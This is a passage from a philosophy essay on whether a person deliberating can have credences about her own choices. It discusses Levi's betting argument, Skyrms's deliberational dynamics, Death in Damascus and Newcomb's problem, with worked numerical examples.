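If the diner bets and orders at the same moment, she may be making one choice rather than two. Levi took this view in essays of 1989 and 1991, which he reprinted in his 1997 book *The Covenant of Reason*. The earlier essay, *Rationality, Prediction, and Autonomous Choice*, distinguishes between using the principles of rationality to explain and predict behaviour, to set standards of rational health, and to regulate one's own conduct when unsure what to do. Levi's argument about bets concerns the last of these uses.

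Suppose again that white is worth 10 to the diner and red 6. This time someone offers her a bet on the wine she prefers, which pays 5 if she orders white. She now has four combined options, whose values depend on the price of the bet:

| Combined option | Price 4 | Price 5 | Price 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on white, order white | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| Don't bet, order white | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Bet on white, order red | 2 | 1 | 0 |
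| Don't bet, order red | 6 | 6 | 6 |

She should never bet on white and then order red, since she could order red without paying for the bet. While the bet costs less than 5, she also shouldn't order white without it, because she would be giving up a sure profit. That leaves white with the bet and red without it. At a price of 4, the first is worth 11 and the second 6. At a price of 5, the bet gains her nothing, but white with the bet is still worth 10, no less than any other option. Only above 5 does she do better to refuse the bet. The most she would pay is therefore the whole prize, so her betting rate for white is 1. If her betting rate is her credence, she is certain that she will order white.

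The size of her preference makes no difference. She would have the same betting rate if red were worth 9.99.

According to the weak thesis, red is then no longer one of her options. The same reasoning applies to every inferior option in every choice, so a person with act credences would only ever have the best options open to her. Levi called this "death to any non trivial account of rational choice", though he did not call it a contradiction. A principle of choice is supposed to permit white and forbid red when the diner could order either. If she can only do what the principle permits, it forbids none of her options, so she could not use it to avoid a mistake and nobody else could use it to criticise her for one. Levi thought it better to give up the act credences.

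Hájek rejects the step that makes the diner certain of what she will choose. He argues that whether a person is rational is a question of fact, and that her evidence seldom removes all doubt about it. Even if the diner is certain that she will choose rationally, and so order the wine with the higher expected utility, she may not yet have worked out which wine that is. A perfect reasoner would see the answer at once, but Hájek replies that such a reasoner wouldn't need to deliberate.

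Ties cause a different difficulty. Suppose both wines are worth 10. The diner would pay the full prize for a bet on white and then order white, and she would as willingly do the same with red. Rabinowicz points out that, by Levi's reasoning, she would have a credence of 1 in each, which is impossible. The argument would then rule out act credences without the weak thesis. Levi agrees that this would be absurd, but answers that no rational person would pay the full prize for both bets, and that a tie settles only her betting rate for "red or white", which is 1. He is right about buying both bets. But if someone offers her only the bet on white, by the table's reasoning she would still pay up to the full prize, and Levi doesn't explain why that price should reveal her credence when she prefers white but not when the wines are tied.

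### Why future choices are different

Levi allowed people to predict what they will do at other times. In *Consequentialism and sequential choice* (1991), he describes an agent who first chooses between A and B. If she chooses A, she then chooses between 1 and 2, and if she chooses B, between 3 and 4. The diner is in this position when she is deciding between a steakhouse and a fish restaurant, each of which will offer her red or white wine.

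She can choose a restaurant from the street, but she can't order wine yet. Levi therefore allows her a credence that she will order red if she goes to the steakhouse. If someone offers her a bet on it, she can accept or refuse, but she can't yet choose "bet on red and order red". The argument that drove her betting rate to 1 requires that combined option, so it doesn't apply here.

The distinction creates a problem for decision theorists who replace a series of choices with a single choice among complete plans, such as "steakhouse, then red wine". Levi denies that the single choice is equivalent to the series. An agent can have a credence about which wine she will choose if she will choose it later, but not if she is choosing a complete plan, because the wine is then part of her present choice.

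Some philosophers would extend the ban to future choices. Frederic Schick argued that people can agonise over a choice long before they make it, so it is already an option for them. Rabinowicz replies with a game that shows a drawback of this extension. The first player can stop at once, which gives each player 9, or pass. If she passes, the second player can stop, which gives each player nothing, or pass back. The first player then chooses between nothing for each and 10 for each.

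The last choice is easy, but she has to predict it when she makes her first. If her credence that the second player will pass back and that she will then choose the 10 is below 0.9, she should stop and take the 9. A person who could form no expectation about her own last move would have no basis for choosing her first.

Spohn's view moved towards Levi's. In 1977 he denied that the remark "It's very unlikely that I shall wear my shorts outdoors next winter" expresses a real probability for an act. On his reading, the speaker thinks it unlikely that wearing shorts will be the best choice, as it might be if the winter were unusually warm or if someone offered 1,000 marks for it. Rabinowicz reports that by 1999 Spohn accepted that a person can have credences about her future acts. In *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion*, Spohn also allows her a belief about an act she has just decided on, since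 she may well believe that she will carry out her intention. He leaves this belief out of his model of the decision because it plays no part in forming the intention.

### A credence with nothing to do

Spohn's 1977 paper has another argument, which doesn't involve bets. He later told Rabinowicz that this argument was the source of the strong thesis's intuitive appeal. To choose, the diner needs to know how much she likes each wine, which depends on what she thinks will follow from ordering it and how much she would like that. She then orders the wine she likes most, "be its probability as it may". A credence about her order would make no difference to her preferences or her choice, so nobody could infer it from them. Spohn concluded that there is no reason to include such a credence in a model of her decision.

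Rabinowicz answers that a useless credence may do no harm, so the diner has no reason to drop her credence of 0.7. He also suggests that such credences can be useful, because a person who thinks she is very unlikely to choose an option, and doesn't find it attractive at first sight, can skip considering it further. Spohn replied that decision theory is not a theory of how people deliberate, and that no adequate theory of deliberation existed.

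Hájek borrows a comparison from Edward Elliott. In Leonard Savage's standard theory, how much a person likes an event she can't influence also plays no part in her choice. The diner may hope that the kitchen is serving beef, whichever wine she orders, and nobody infers from the theory that she has no such hope. The comparison seems to me decisive against inferring that a person lacks an attitude because the model doesn't need it, but it doesn't affect Spohn's narrower claim about what belongs in a model of choice.

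### When someone else places the bet

Levi's table treats betting and ordering as one choice by one person, which Rabinowicz thinks is the flaw in the argument. The argument shows that the diner is willing to bet on white and order white together, but not that she is willing to take the bet by itself, which is what a betting rate is supposed to measure. He compares her to a motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle who is willing to swerve into another lane and accelerate at the same time, but is not willing to accelerate if he has any doubt about whether he will swerve.

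Similarly, a bet that costs 5 and pays 5 if the diner orders white is harmless when she both takes it and orders white. By itself, the bet can't win her anything and might lose her 5. If her credence that she will order white is 0.9, she should pay at most 4.50 for the bet by itself, so her betting rate is 0.9, not 1.

Levi answers that his example leaves no room for doubt, because the diner can choose the bet and the white wine together, and will get both if she does. She could consider the bet by itself only if the wine were not hers to choose, for example because her companion was ordering for the table. She could then accept or refuse the bet, but her preference for white would be irrelevant to that decision. Levi agrees that she could then have an ordinary credence about the wine, but she would no longer be deliberating about it.

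Rabinowicz agrees that a deliberating person has no betting rates for her present options, and concludes that credences are not always betting rates. Hájek makes the same point with a bet that pays him a million dollars if he falls asleep tonight. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep, but the bet would keep him awake, so his response to it would be a poor guide to his present confidence. The philosopher James Joyce, in *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002), likewise blames a flawed model of how to measure belief. Levi replies that he always meant his argument to depend on treating credences as betting rates, and that a credence that can't serve as one is no use in deliberation. Both sides therefore accept that the deliberating diner has no betting rate for her order, but they disagree about whether she can have a credence without one.

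In Spohn's argument, Levi's argument and Liu and Price's table, one undivided person both places the bet and performs the act. A waiter who bets on the diner's order has no say over what she drinks, so he has to consider the odds. He will buy both of Rabinowicz's bets on red if his credence in red is above two-thirds, and neither if it is below. A predicting part of the diner could be in the waiter's position, free to accept or refuse a bet but unable to order the wine, while her choosing part deliberates. The predicting part would then meet Levi's condition for an ordinary credence, although Levi does not draw that conclusion.

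Even if the two parts were separate, the choosing part would still have to be unaware of the bet or indifferent to the winnings. If the waiter promised to share his winnings with the diner, his bet would give her a reason to order red, and the odds he accepted would no longer show what he had believed before betting.

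## Deliberation as mutual adjustment of prediction and choice (from 1990)

Spohn and Levi distrusted bets on one's own act because such a bet changes the choice it is supposed to measure. The American philosopher Brian Skyrms built a theory of deliberation around a similar kind of feedback. In his 1990 book *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation*, a person deliberates by going round a loop in which her credences about what she will do affect how good her options look, which in turn affects those credences.

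In most choices the loop does nothing. Whether the diner expects to order red tells her nothing about what the kitchen is serving, so she can work out the two expected utilities once and order. The loop matters when her act is evidence about something that affects the outcome, as in a story that Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1978. Death works from an appointment book, which he fills in weeks ahead from very reliable predictions of where people will be. A woman in Damascus runs into Death, who tells her that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or travel to Aleppo, and she will die if and only if she is in the city written in the book. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, calls her Tereza and gives the outcomes these utilities:

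| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| Go to Aleppo | 9 | −1 |

Survival is worth 10 to her and the journey costs 1. Let x be her credence that she will go to Aleppo, and suppose that Death's predictions are never wrong. Then x is also her credence that Death will be in Aleppo. Causal decision theory weighs the outcomes by this credence, whichever act it is evaluating, because her travelling can't change what is in the book:

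Go: 9(1 − x) − x = 9 − 10x  
Stay: 10x

If Tereza is sure she will go, going is worth −1 and staying is worth 10. If she is sure she will stay, staying is worth 0 and going is worth 9. In both cases, she prefers the city she does not expect to be in.

### The updating rule

Skyrms calls a person's credences about her present options her state of indecision. The status quo is the average value of the options, weighted by those credences. An option's covetability is the amount by which it beats the status quo, or zero if it doesn't. Pacuit (2012), in *Models of Strategic Reasoning*, sets out the rule that Skyrms adapted from a construction by the mathematician John Nash:

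new credence in A = [k × old credence in A + covetability of A] / [k + sum of all covetabilities]

The constant k is an "index of caution". The larger it is, the more slowly the person moves towards options that look better than the status quo.

Suppose k = 10 and Tereza starts with x = 0.8. Going is then worth 1 and staying is worth 8, so the status quo is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4. Staying is worth 5.6 more than the status quo, and going is worth less.

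new x = (10 × 0.8 + 0) / (10 + 5.6) = 0.513

She then revalues the options. Staying is still better, but only by 5.13 to 3.87, so the next round moves x less, to 0.482, and the one after that to 0.467. The process converges to x = 0.45, where both cities are worth 4.5 and the rule makes no further change.

A less cautious Tereza never settles at the resting point. With k = 1, her first step overshoots it, taking her from 0.8 to 0.121. Going then looks so good that she jumps to 0.870, and she eventually swings between about 0.10 and 0.88 for as long as she keeps thinking.

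A deliberational equilibrium is a state that another round of deliberation would leave unchanged. The state includes the person's credences about the world as well as those about her acts. Skyrms's main result covers every rule that "seeks the good", meaning that it raises the credence of an act only if the act is better than the status quo, and raises the total credence of all such acts. If her credences about the world respond continuously to her credences about her acts, at least one equilibrium exists, and all rules that seek the good have the same equilibria. She may still not reach an equilibrium, as the swings with k = 1 show.

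According to Skyrms, the agent doesn't just take the better option after her first calculation because it would be incoherent to stop if she thinks that further deliberation might change her decision and has no downside. But his rules can keep her deliberating after that reason no longer applies. In *Dynamic Deliberation*, Harper (1993) gives a game in which one player can be certain of her opponent's reply after a single round. Under another of Skyrms's rules, her credence that she will make her best move still rises only gradually, from 0.5 to 0.667, 0.8 and 0.889, and is short of 1 after eight rounds, although she has had nothing to learn since the first.

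### Two parts that react to each other

Skyrms describes a single deliberator, so dividing her into parts is an interpretation, though an easy one to make. The predicting part holds x and the corresponding credences about Death. The choosing part uses those credences to value the two cities and leans towards the better one. The predicting part then revises x in light of that lean. On this reading, k measures how much weight the predicting part gives to its old forecast relative to the latest lean.

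A single mind that kept changing its view would produce the same numbers, but the interpretation explains why x is a forecast, since x is a credence about something that the part holding it does not control. Skyrms's process also lets the contrary diner's choosing part see the forecast and respond by degrees, as an alternative to hiding the forecast from that part. If neither wine has any other attraction for her, she settles at 0.5.

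Skyrms also applied the model to games, where the predictor and the chooser are different people. In each round, every player works through the others' calculations and uses the results to predict what they will do. If the players have common knowledge of their starting credences and rules, they are all at a deliberational equilibrium exactly when they are at a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others'.

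Harper objects that the result can depend too much on the starting point. In one of his examples, the first player can take 0.6 and end the game, or play L or R. The second player then answers l or r without seeing which was played, and wants to match L with l and R with r. L is worth 1 to the first player if the answer is l and 0 if it is r, while R is worth 0.8 and 0.2 respectively. If both players start with equal credences, L and R each have an expected value of 0.5, so the first player moves towards taking the 0.6. The second player has no reason to favour either answer, and the process ends there. Harper argues that rational players would do better. A first player who expected R to be answered correctly would expect only 0.2 from it, less than the 0.6 she could take. A second player who gets a turn should therefore conclude that she played L, and both should settle on L and l.

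Harper has a more technical worry about what the players learn. If a player learns only that her credences about her own acts have changed, her credences about her opponent, given each of those acts, should stay the same. Harper took two successive rounds of one of Skyrms's games, solved for those fixed credences, and found that one of them would have to be 1.2, which is above the maximum of 1. So the players must be learning from the replayed calculations, and cannot simply be treating their own leanings as signs of what the opponent will do. Tereza's case passes this check because her credence that Death is in Aleppo is always 1 given that she goes and 0 given that she stays.

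### What happens at 0.45

At x = 0.45 Tereza's choosing part has no reason to prefer either city, but she will be in one of them tomorrow. Harper treats the equilibrium as the best estimate of what she would do if forced to choose in that state. This estimate forecasts an act only if something in her, such as a chance device, sends her to Aleppo with probability 0.45. Khan reports that on Joyce's version of the theory she can choose the mixture if she has such a device, while in Skyrms's model she can choose only between the two cities and remains undecided.

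Without a device, Tereza has to break the tie in some other way. Suppose she always breaks ties by staying put. A predicting part with this information would forecast a probability of 0, not 0.45, that she goes to Aleppo. At 0, going looks better by 9, and the process would start again. So 0.45 can be stable as a measure of her inclination even though it is a poor prediction of what she does when she breaks ties this way.

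Her prospects also depend on whether Death foresees her indecision or her act. Suppose he can see only that she is undecided, and goes to Aleppo with a probability of 0.45. If she goes there with the same probability, independently of him, she survives 49.5% of the time, and being undecided really is worth 4.5. But in the story he foresees her act, so she dies wherever she goes. She still pays for the journey 45% of the time, which gives her an average of −0.45. Under evidential decision theory, her going to Aleppo is a sign that Death is there, so she should stay and save the fare.

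Arif Ahmed, a defender of the evidential theory, gives the traveller another option. For a small fee she can let a coin choose the city, and Death can't predict the toss. Whatever the book contains, the toss is worth the average of 10x and 9 − 10x, which is 4.5, minus the fee. The blog post *Dicing with death* points out that a causal decision-maker can't settle on either city, because leaning towards one makes the other look better. The only equilibrium seems to be complete indecision between the cities, with certainty that she will not toss the coin. She rejects the toss because at x = 0.45 each city also looks worth 4.5, with no fee. But against a Death who foresees her act, the toss would leave her almost 5 better off.

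A side bet shows the conflict between the parts. Arbital's *Death in Damascus* offers the traveller a ticket that costs $1 and pays $11 if she survives. Suppose travel is free and her deliberation has settled on a probability of 0.5 for each city. Each city, considered separately, seems to give her an even chance of survival, so her choosing part values the ticket at $5.50 and buys it. But her predicting part is certain that Death will be wherever she is and that the ticket will therefore lose, so the agent as a whole has wasted $1.

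### Beliefs that make themselves true

In his 2002 reply to Levi, Joyce explains the role of act credences in a process like Skyrms's. He argues that a person's beliefs about her own decisions are, under the right conditions, self-fulfilling. If the diner becomes certain that she is deciding on red, she is deciding on red. Joyce takes from the philosopher David Velleman the idea that this gives her a kind of "epistemic freedom". If someone knows that believing a thing would make it true, and that believing the opposite would make the opposite true, she may believe either, because she will have evidence for whichever she adopts.

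Joyce thinks that as the diner considers the wines, her confidence that she is deciding on red rises and falls with how good red looks compared with white, so she does not decide by picking a belief at random. She has decided when she is certain. Joyce separates the decision from the act and connects them by a condition he calls Efficacy, which says that if she decides on red, she will order red. Her credence about the act therefore follows from her credence about the decision.

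These credences explain what she does but don't justify it. Joyce agrees with his opponents that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is a fallacy, and he doesn't use the probability of an act to calculate its expected utility. He calls act credences "a kind of epiphenomena", which is close to Levi's phrase. But he thinks we can't describe how a decision comes about without mentioning the person's growing confidence that she is making it. Someone who has that confidence and accepts Efficacy will also have a credence about the act.

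Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, added the evidential autonomy thesis, which holds that a rational agent may legitimately ignore any evidence about what she is likely to do while she is deliberating. The diner, for example, may set aside the fact that she ordered red wine on seventy of her last hundred visits. In a reply to Richard Jeffrey, Joyce argues that an agent's beliefs about the acts now open to her are so closely tied to the causes of those acts that she can create evidence strong enough to outweigh the earlier correlations.

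A footnote limits the thesis to acts that the agent is deliberating about now and thinks depend only on her decision. This answers much of the worry about the marathon runner who has kept 30% of her resolutions. Whether she trains in the rain in November depends on choices she will make in November, so the thesis does not allow her to ignore her record on those.

Liu and Price regard Joyce's thesis as a restatement of the claim that deliberation crowds out prediction. They also point out that a follower of Ramsey could accept act credences in a process with many steps. After each step the person has a partial intention and can form a credence in light of it. But Ramsey would deny that she needs one while taking the step. On this view, Tereza's 0.513 is a credence about where her last round of thinking left her, so it is again a record of inclination.

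Self-fulfilment also helps Tereza less than it helps the diner. If she is certain that she is deciding on Aleppo, her belief makes itself true, but it is also her best evidence that Death is in Aleppo. It therefore removes her reason for going, and she can't keep the belief. If she instead gives Aleppo a probability of 0.45, it is hard to say what would count as fulfilling that belief, since tomorrow she will be in one city or the other.

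A case from *More decision theory stuff* (Pruss, 2025) tests the claim that one may ignore one's record. A nearly perfect predictor has put $100 in one of two boxes, A or B, depending on which he thought you would choose. You have evidence that you are 75% likely to choose A. You conclude that the money is probably in A, so you take A, and Pruss notes that causal decision theory supports this reasoning. If the predictor is perfect, the expected value of A is $75 and that of B is $25, so Skyrms's process raises your probability of choosing A from 0.75 to 1. If that probability had started at 0.25, the process would have led you to choose B.

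This is very close to "I am likely to do this, so I should". Joyce can reply that the likelihood of the act matters only as evidence about where the money is. That is correct, but the forecast still gives you a reason to fulfil it. If the predictor instead puts $200 in B when he expects you to choose B, then at 0.75 A is still worth $75 and B only $50, so the process leads to A and $100. If you had ignored your record and started from 0.5, B would have been worth $100 and A $50, and you would have ended with $200. Autonomy earns you more here, although the thesis only permits you to ignore the evidence and doesn't require it. Some later models go further and have the agent choose the best fixed point.

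### Where deliberation should end

In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) took from the singer Édith Piaf the principle that rational people never make a decision they foresee regretting. Formally, a person's current desire for something must equal the desire she expects to have for it later. Tereza can't satisfy the principle by settling on either city. If she settles on Aleppo, she will think that staying would have been better by 11, and if on Damascus, that going would have been better by 9. Arntzenius therefore ends deliberation with a mixed decision, divided between the two cities in the equilibrium proportions.

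Joyce's 2012 paper on regret and instability ends in the same state but treats it differently. He says a person should decide only after using all the information available to her, including what she learns from her own deliberation. At x = 0.8 Tereza hasn't done this, because her preference for staying depends on a credence that this preference is about to change. At 0.45 she has, and since both cities are then equally good, she may pick either. Brad Armendt relaxes the requirement by letting her stop earlier if deliberating is burdensome or time is short.

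Tereza will regret whichever city she picks. In a handout, Joyce (2009) distinguished a strong and a weak principle about such regret. The strong principle forbids any act that you know you will regret choosing, so it forbids both cities. The weak one forbids such an act only if there is an alternative you would not regret, so it permits both cities if Tereza has no chance device. The weak principle seems better for her, since she has to be somewhere. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, also tentatively prefers Joyce's proposal, on the ground that the argument for mixed decisions calculates expected utilities incorrectly in many such cases.

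Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that aiming for an equilibrium is always wise. He imagines that Death predicts correctly only 60% of the time, but that Death's sister will kill you if you end up unsure what you will do. You then have a 40% chance of surviving if you commit to either city, but none if you reach the equilibrium. Schwarz wants decision theory to provide instructions for building an ideal agent, and an agent built to deliberate until nothing changes would die in this case.

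Another response is to stop relying on values that change with the decision. Jack Spencer and Ian Wells proposed in 2019 that a decision rule should not use quantities to which the person lacks "stable access". *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) applies their test to a version of Newcomb's problem with an added bet on whether the predictor was right. Someone who tentatively decides to take one box comes to think the predictor expected this. She then expects to do better by taking both boxes and betting that he was wrong. Causal expected utility therefore fails the test in that problem, as it does in Tereza's, where going is worth 9 until she decides to go. The same paper argues that first impressions should not determine where deliberation ends, which also counts against the process in Pruss's example.

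### Can deliberation reconcile the two theories?

So far Tereza has followed causal decision theory. An evidential theorist can deliberate in Skyrms's way too, and some philosophers hoped that she would then reach the same conclusions as the causal theorist. They tried the idea on Newcomb's problem, the choice between box A, which may hold a million dollars, and both boxes, which adds a sure $1,000. Let p be your credence that the million is there given that you take A alone, and q the same credence given that you take both. The evidential values are:

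A alone: 1,000,000p  
Both: 1,000,000q + 1,000

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, taking A alone is worth 900,000 and taking both is worth 101,000. Taking both is better only when the gap between p and q falls below 0.001.

Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that the gap should disappear for a rational person, because whatever the predictor relied on can influence a rational choice only through the chooser's beliefs and desires. Once she knows these, she learns nothing more about the prediction from her act. If your little finger tickled whenever the million was in the box, and you felt it tickle, you would not need to treat your choice as a clue. Eells thought that knowledge of your own beliefs and desires, which he called a metatickle, also makes that unnecessary.

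Skyrms modelled this by letting the gap close as a person becomes certain what she will do, and found that it doesn't produce agreement. Suppose the gap is 3.2y(1 − y), where y is her credence that she will take both boxes. When she is evenly undecided, the gap is 0.8, so taking A alone looks far better and y falls. The gap narrows as y falls, reaching 0.001 at y = 0.0003, where the two options are equally good and the process stops. She is almost sure that she will take one box but, in Skyrms's words, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". She would have ended by taking both only if she had begun almost certain that she would.

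Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, thinks this process stops too soon. If the two options are equally good but her act still seems to be evidence about the box, she has more to learn about her own reasons. Huttegger therefore makes the gap shrink as she deliberates, however certain she is about her act. If each round halves an initial gap of 0.8, she leans towards one box for nine rounds. After the tenth, the gap is below 0.001, taking both looks better, and y starts to rise towards 1. Huttegger proves that this happens from practically any starting point and for a wide range of rules, provided the gap keeps closing. The evidential theorist then takes both boxes, as the causal theorist does.

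The argument assumes that a deliberating person can have act credences, and Huttegger leaves Levi's objections aside. Its success also depends partly on the structure of Newcomb's problem, as Khan found by applying the same method to Death in Damascus. Let p now be Tereza's credence that Death is in Aleppo given that she stays, and q the same credence given that she goes. Staying is worth 10p and going 9 − 10q, so she prefers to stay when p + q exceeds 0.9. Deliberation reduces the difference between the two credences to zero, which is enough in Newcomb's problem because the preference there depends on that difference. Tereza's preference depends on the sum of her credences, which isn't determined by making them equal.

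Khan thinks it most plausible that the two credences move towards each other at the same rate and meet at their average, which leaves their sum unchanged. Suppose Tereza believes that Death catches 99% of those who stay and 99% of those who go. Then p is 0.01 and q is 0.99. Their sum is 1, so she ends up certain that she will stay. If she believes that he catches only 85% of those who go, the sum is 0.86, and she ends up certain that she will go. The causal theorist rests at about 0.45 in the first case. (Khan gives 0.474, which is the answer if Tereza pays for the journey only when she survives it.) The evidential theorist would rest there too only by closing the gap at exactly the right moment, with exactly the right credences, and Khan reasonably calls such an agreement forced.

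Huttegger accepts that the two theories can disagree, even about Newcomb's problem. If someone believes that the predictor knows more about how she makes decisions than she can find out by reflecting, the gap remains, and if it is wide enough, the evidential theory still recommends taking one box. Huttegger says that such a person does not see herself as acting "with integrity", because she thinks that something besides her beliefs, desires and principle of choice affects what she does. David Lewis raised this difficulty in 1981, objecting that decision theory should also advise people who know themselves imperfectly. Huttegger replies that the aim is to compare the two theories at their best.

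Huttegger describes the person without integrity as "of two minds", one transparent to her and the other a realm of hidden influences. In terms of parts, the two theories agree about Newcomb's problem if the predicting part can discover everything that influences the choosing part. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec's model of an actor and an interpreter requires some of the actor's motives to stay hidden, since otherwise the interpreter's grades would not be informative. The marathon runner is probably closer to their model than to Huttegger's, because a bookmaker who has seen her record may well know something about her next decision that she can't discover by deliberating.

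## One module that predicts and one that chooses (2001 to 2007)

In Skyrms's process, the part of a person that chooses always has her latest forecast of what she will do. A model can instead keep the forecast but hide it from the part that chooses. Rabinowicz describes this arrangement in a 2002 article on the dispute over act credences, which he had also discussed in *Does deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* (2001).

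Separating prediction from choice answers the puzzle of why the diner's credence of 0.7 from this morning should vanish at the table when she still has the evidence for it. Levi's answer was that she has to "contract" her beliefs, which means giving one up without replacing it. People usually do this when they find a fault in their evidence, but the diner doesn't find one by starting to deliberate. Rabinowicz suggests that she need not lose the credence. A "credence module" makes her estimates and a separate module makes her choices. The choice module needs some of the estimates, such as how likely the kitchen is to serve beef, but a screen could block others, including any forecast of the choice itself.

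Rabinowicz finds this reading more plausible than the claim that a person can't predict her own choice, and credits Spohn with a similar suggestion in 1978. But he offers the reading on behalf of his opponents. He himself thinks a deliberating person can have credences about which act she will choose and has no need to hide them.

The philosopher Howard Sobel told Rabinowicz that the modular theory might be common sense in fashionable terminology. Someone who is deciding what to do isn't wondering what she will do, but if a friend interrupts to ask, she finds that she already has an opinion. Sobel thought nobody would claim that the question had created the opinion, except to save an argument. His remark counts against contraction, but it also suggests that the screen between the modules is thin, since a single question gets past it. Rabinowicz allows for this, because on the modular reading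 the diner can switch freely between predicting and choosing, though she can't predict and choose the same act at once.

Liu and Price explain the missing credence without modules. In their example, Miss Marple is 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she finds new evidence, and she spends the afternoon thinking it over. A constable who reported that afternoon that she is 75% confident would mislead us, because she is between opinions. The old figure may survive as a record, but she no longer relies on it. Deliberation might suspend the diner's 0.7 in the same way. The comparison helps, but Marple has new evidence to work through and the diner has none. Liu and Price acknowledge this difference and rely on a further argument about self-knowledge to account for it.

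Price has also suggested that act credences are "muted" during deliberation, so that they exist but don't guide the decision. Hájek, who reports the idea, compares deliberation on this view to a clutch that disengages the credences from action. He asks what a muted credence is, if something counts as a credence because of how it guides action. The modular reading suggests a partial answer, since a hidden forecast can still guide how the predicting part uses its other estimates.

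### How much the screen has to hide

Hiding the 0.7 alone would achieve little. Suppose that red wine often gives the diner a headache. Her credence that she will have one tomorrow is 0.8 if she orders red, 0.2 if she orders white, and 0.62 overall. The formula that gave her act credence from her companion's pleasure works here too. For any event E that depends on an act A,

P(A) = [P(E) − P(E|not-A)] / [P(E|A) − P(E|not-A)]  
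= (0.62 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.7

The choosing part needs the 0.8 and the 0.2, because they are its reasons for and against each wine. The screen therefore has to hide the 0.62, even in rough form. If the choosing part learned only that a headache was more likely than not, it could infer that red was more likely than not.

Anything that depends on the headache has to be hidden as well. Suppose she will cancel tomorrow's run with probability 0.9 if she has a headache and 0.1 if she doesn't. Her overall credence that she will cancel is then 0.596, which the formula converts back to 0.7. The same is true of events that her choice doesn't cause. Hájek imagines having a twin who faces the same decision and will choose as he does, so a credence about the twin's choice would be a credence about his own.

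Rabinowicz points out that the strong thesis also rules out forecasts of any future act that depends probabilistically on a present one, although Levi wanted to allow such forecasts. In Ainslie's bargain, restraint tonight is evidence of restraint next week. Suppose the diner's credence that she will hold out next week is 0.6 if she holds out tonight, 0.5 if she gives in, and 0.53 overall. Her credence that she will hold out tonight must then be 0.3. The bargain needs only the 0.6 and the 0.5, so it could still work behind a screen, but she couldn't have an overall forecast of next week's drinking while she is deciding about tonight's.

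There is another leak, which Levi had pointed out to Rabinowicz. The strong thesis permits conditional credences about acts, and the diner might have a credence of about 0.903 that she will have ordered red if she has a headache tomorrow, and 0.368 if she doesn't. With the two credences that run the other way, this gives two equations:

P(red) = 0.903 × P(headache) + 0.368 × [1 − P(headache)]  
P(headache) = 0.8 × P(red) + 0.2 × [1 − P(red)]

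Their only solution is about 0.7 for red and 0.62 for a headache. So the screen must also hide some conditional credences that would be harmless on their own.

The remaining credences form an incomplete set. Rabinowicz calls such a set consistent if someone could fill the gaps without breaking the laws of probability. The 0.8 and the 0.2 pass this test, since any act credence between 0 and 1 is compatible with them. They are also enough to rate each wine by the evidential theory. Jeffrey's original theory would need changes, because it derives a probability for every proposition, including acts, from the person's preferences.

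Causal decision theory is harder to apply when the choosing part has no access to the agent's act credences, her credences about what she will do. Tereza evaluates both cities using her credence that Death is in Aleppo, which equals her credence that she will go there. If both credences are hidden from her choosing part, it can't work out the causal value of either city. Hájek argues more generally that causal decision theory seems to need act credences whenever a person's acts are correlated with facts that matter to the outcome but that she can't influence.

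Rabinowicz found a similar difficulty with the absent-minded driver, who reaches each exit without knowing which one it is and has to decide whether to turn off. To judge whether to go straight on, he may first need to estimate how likely he is to turn off at a later exit. But he knows that he will make the later choice with the same beliefs, preferences and reasoning as this one, so the estimate applies equally to what he is about to do now. If a screen hid the estimate from him, he might be unable to choose.

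### The forgotten bet

If someone bets on her own future act and forgets the bet at once, a case Rabinowicz considered, the bet doesn't change what she does. Suppose someone offers the diner a bet that pays $10 if she orders red next Tuesday. The bet will remain in force, but she won't remember it until after she has ordered, so it gives her no motive to order red. If her credence that she will order red is 0.7, she will pay up to $7 for the bet, and that price matches the credence she had before she heard the offer.

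Nobody makes bets like this. Rabinowicz has his opponent defend using a fictional bet to define a real credence, on the grounds that the ordinary method also relies on fiction. If a stranger offers you a bet on tomorrow's weather, you may suspect that the stranger knows something and become less confident, so theorists imagine a bookmaker with no hidden motives, or bets that a random mechanism generates. The forgetful diner is no worse a fiction, provided she is at least logically possible.

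The opponent can still say that there is no time to forget tonight, so the strong thesis holds for tonight's order but not for Tuesday's. Ledwig (2005) also defends the restriction to present acts in *The no probabilities for acts-principle*, arguing that it is the better way to understand the ban on act credences.

Forgetting divides the diner into an earlier self who bets and a later self who chooses the wine without knowing about the bet. A screen could make the same division at a single moment, because the choosing part has nothing to forget if it never had access to the bet. The predicting part could then bet on tonight's order while the choosing part was still considering it. Rabinowicz does not combine the two ideas in this way, but they suggest an answer to the objection that there is no time to forget.

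This answer creates a problem, because accepting a bet is a choice, and on his division all choices belong to the choice module. A predicting part that could buy and sell bets would need some power to choose, even if it could never order wine. We could avoid this by asking the predicting part only to name a fair price, without betting, but then the price would no longer show what anyone was prepared to do.

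### A commitment to buy or sell

Rabinowicz also designed a bet, which he calls a betting commitment, that the diner could know about and remember. She agrees on a price for a bet that she will order red, and agrees to take whichever side the other party later demands. The buyer pays the seller the price, and the seller pays the buyer a prize if the diner orders red.

Suppose again that the prize is 10 and her credence in red is 0.7, so that the bet is worth 7 to her. The table gives her expected gain on each side:

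| Price | If she has to buy | If she has to sell | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

To decide whether to accept, she needs to consider how likely she is to be on each side. Let P be her credence in red, S the prize, C the price and q the probability that she will have to buy. The commitment is worth

q(PS − C) + (1 − q)(C − PS) = (2q − 1)(PS − C).

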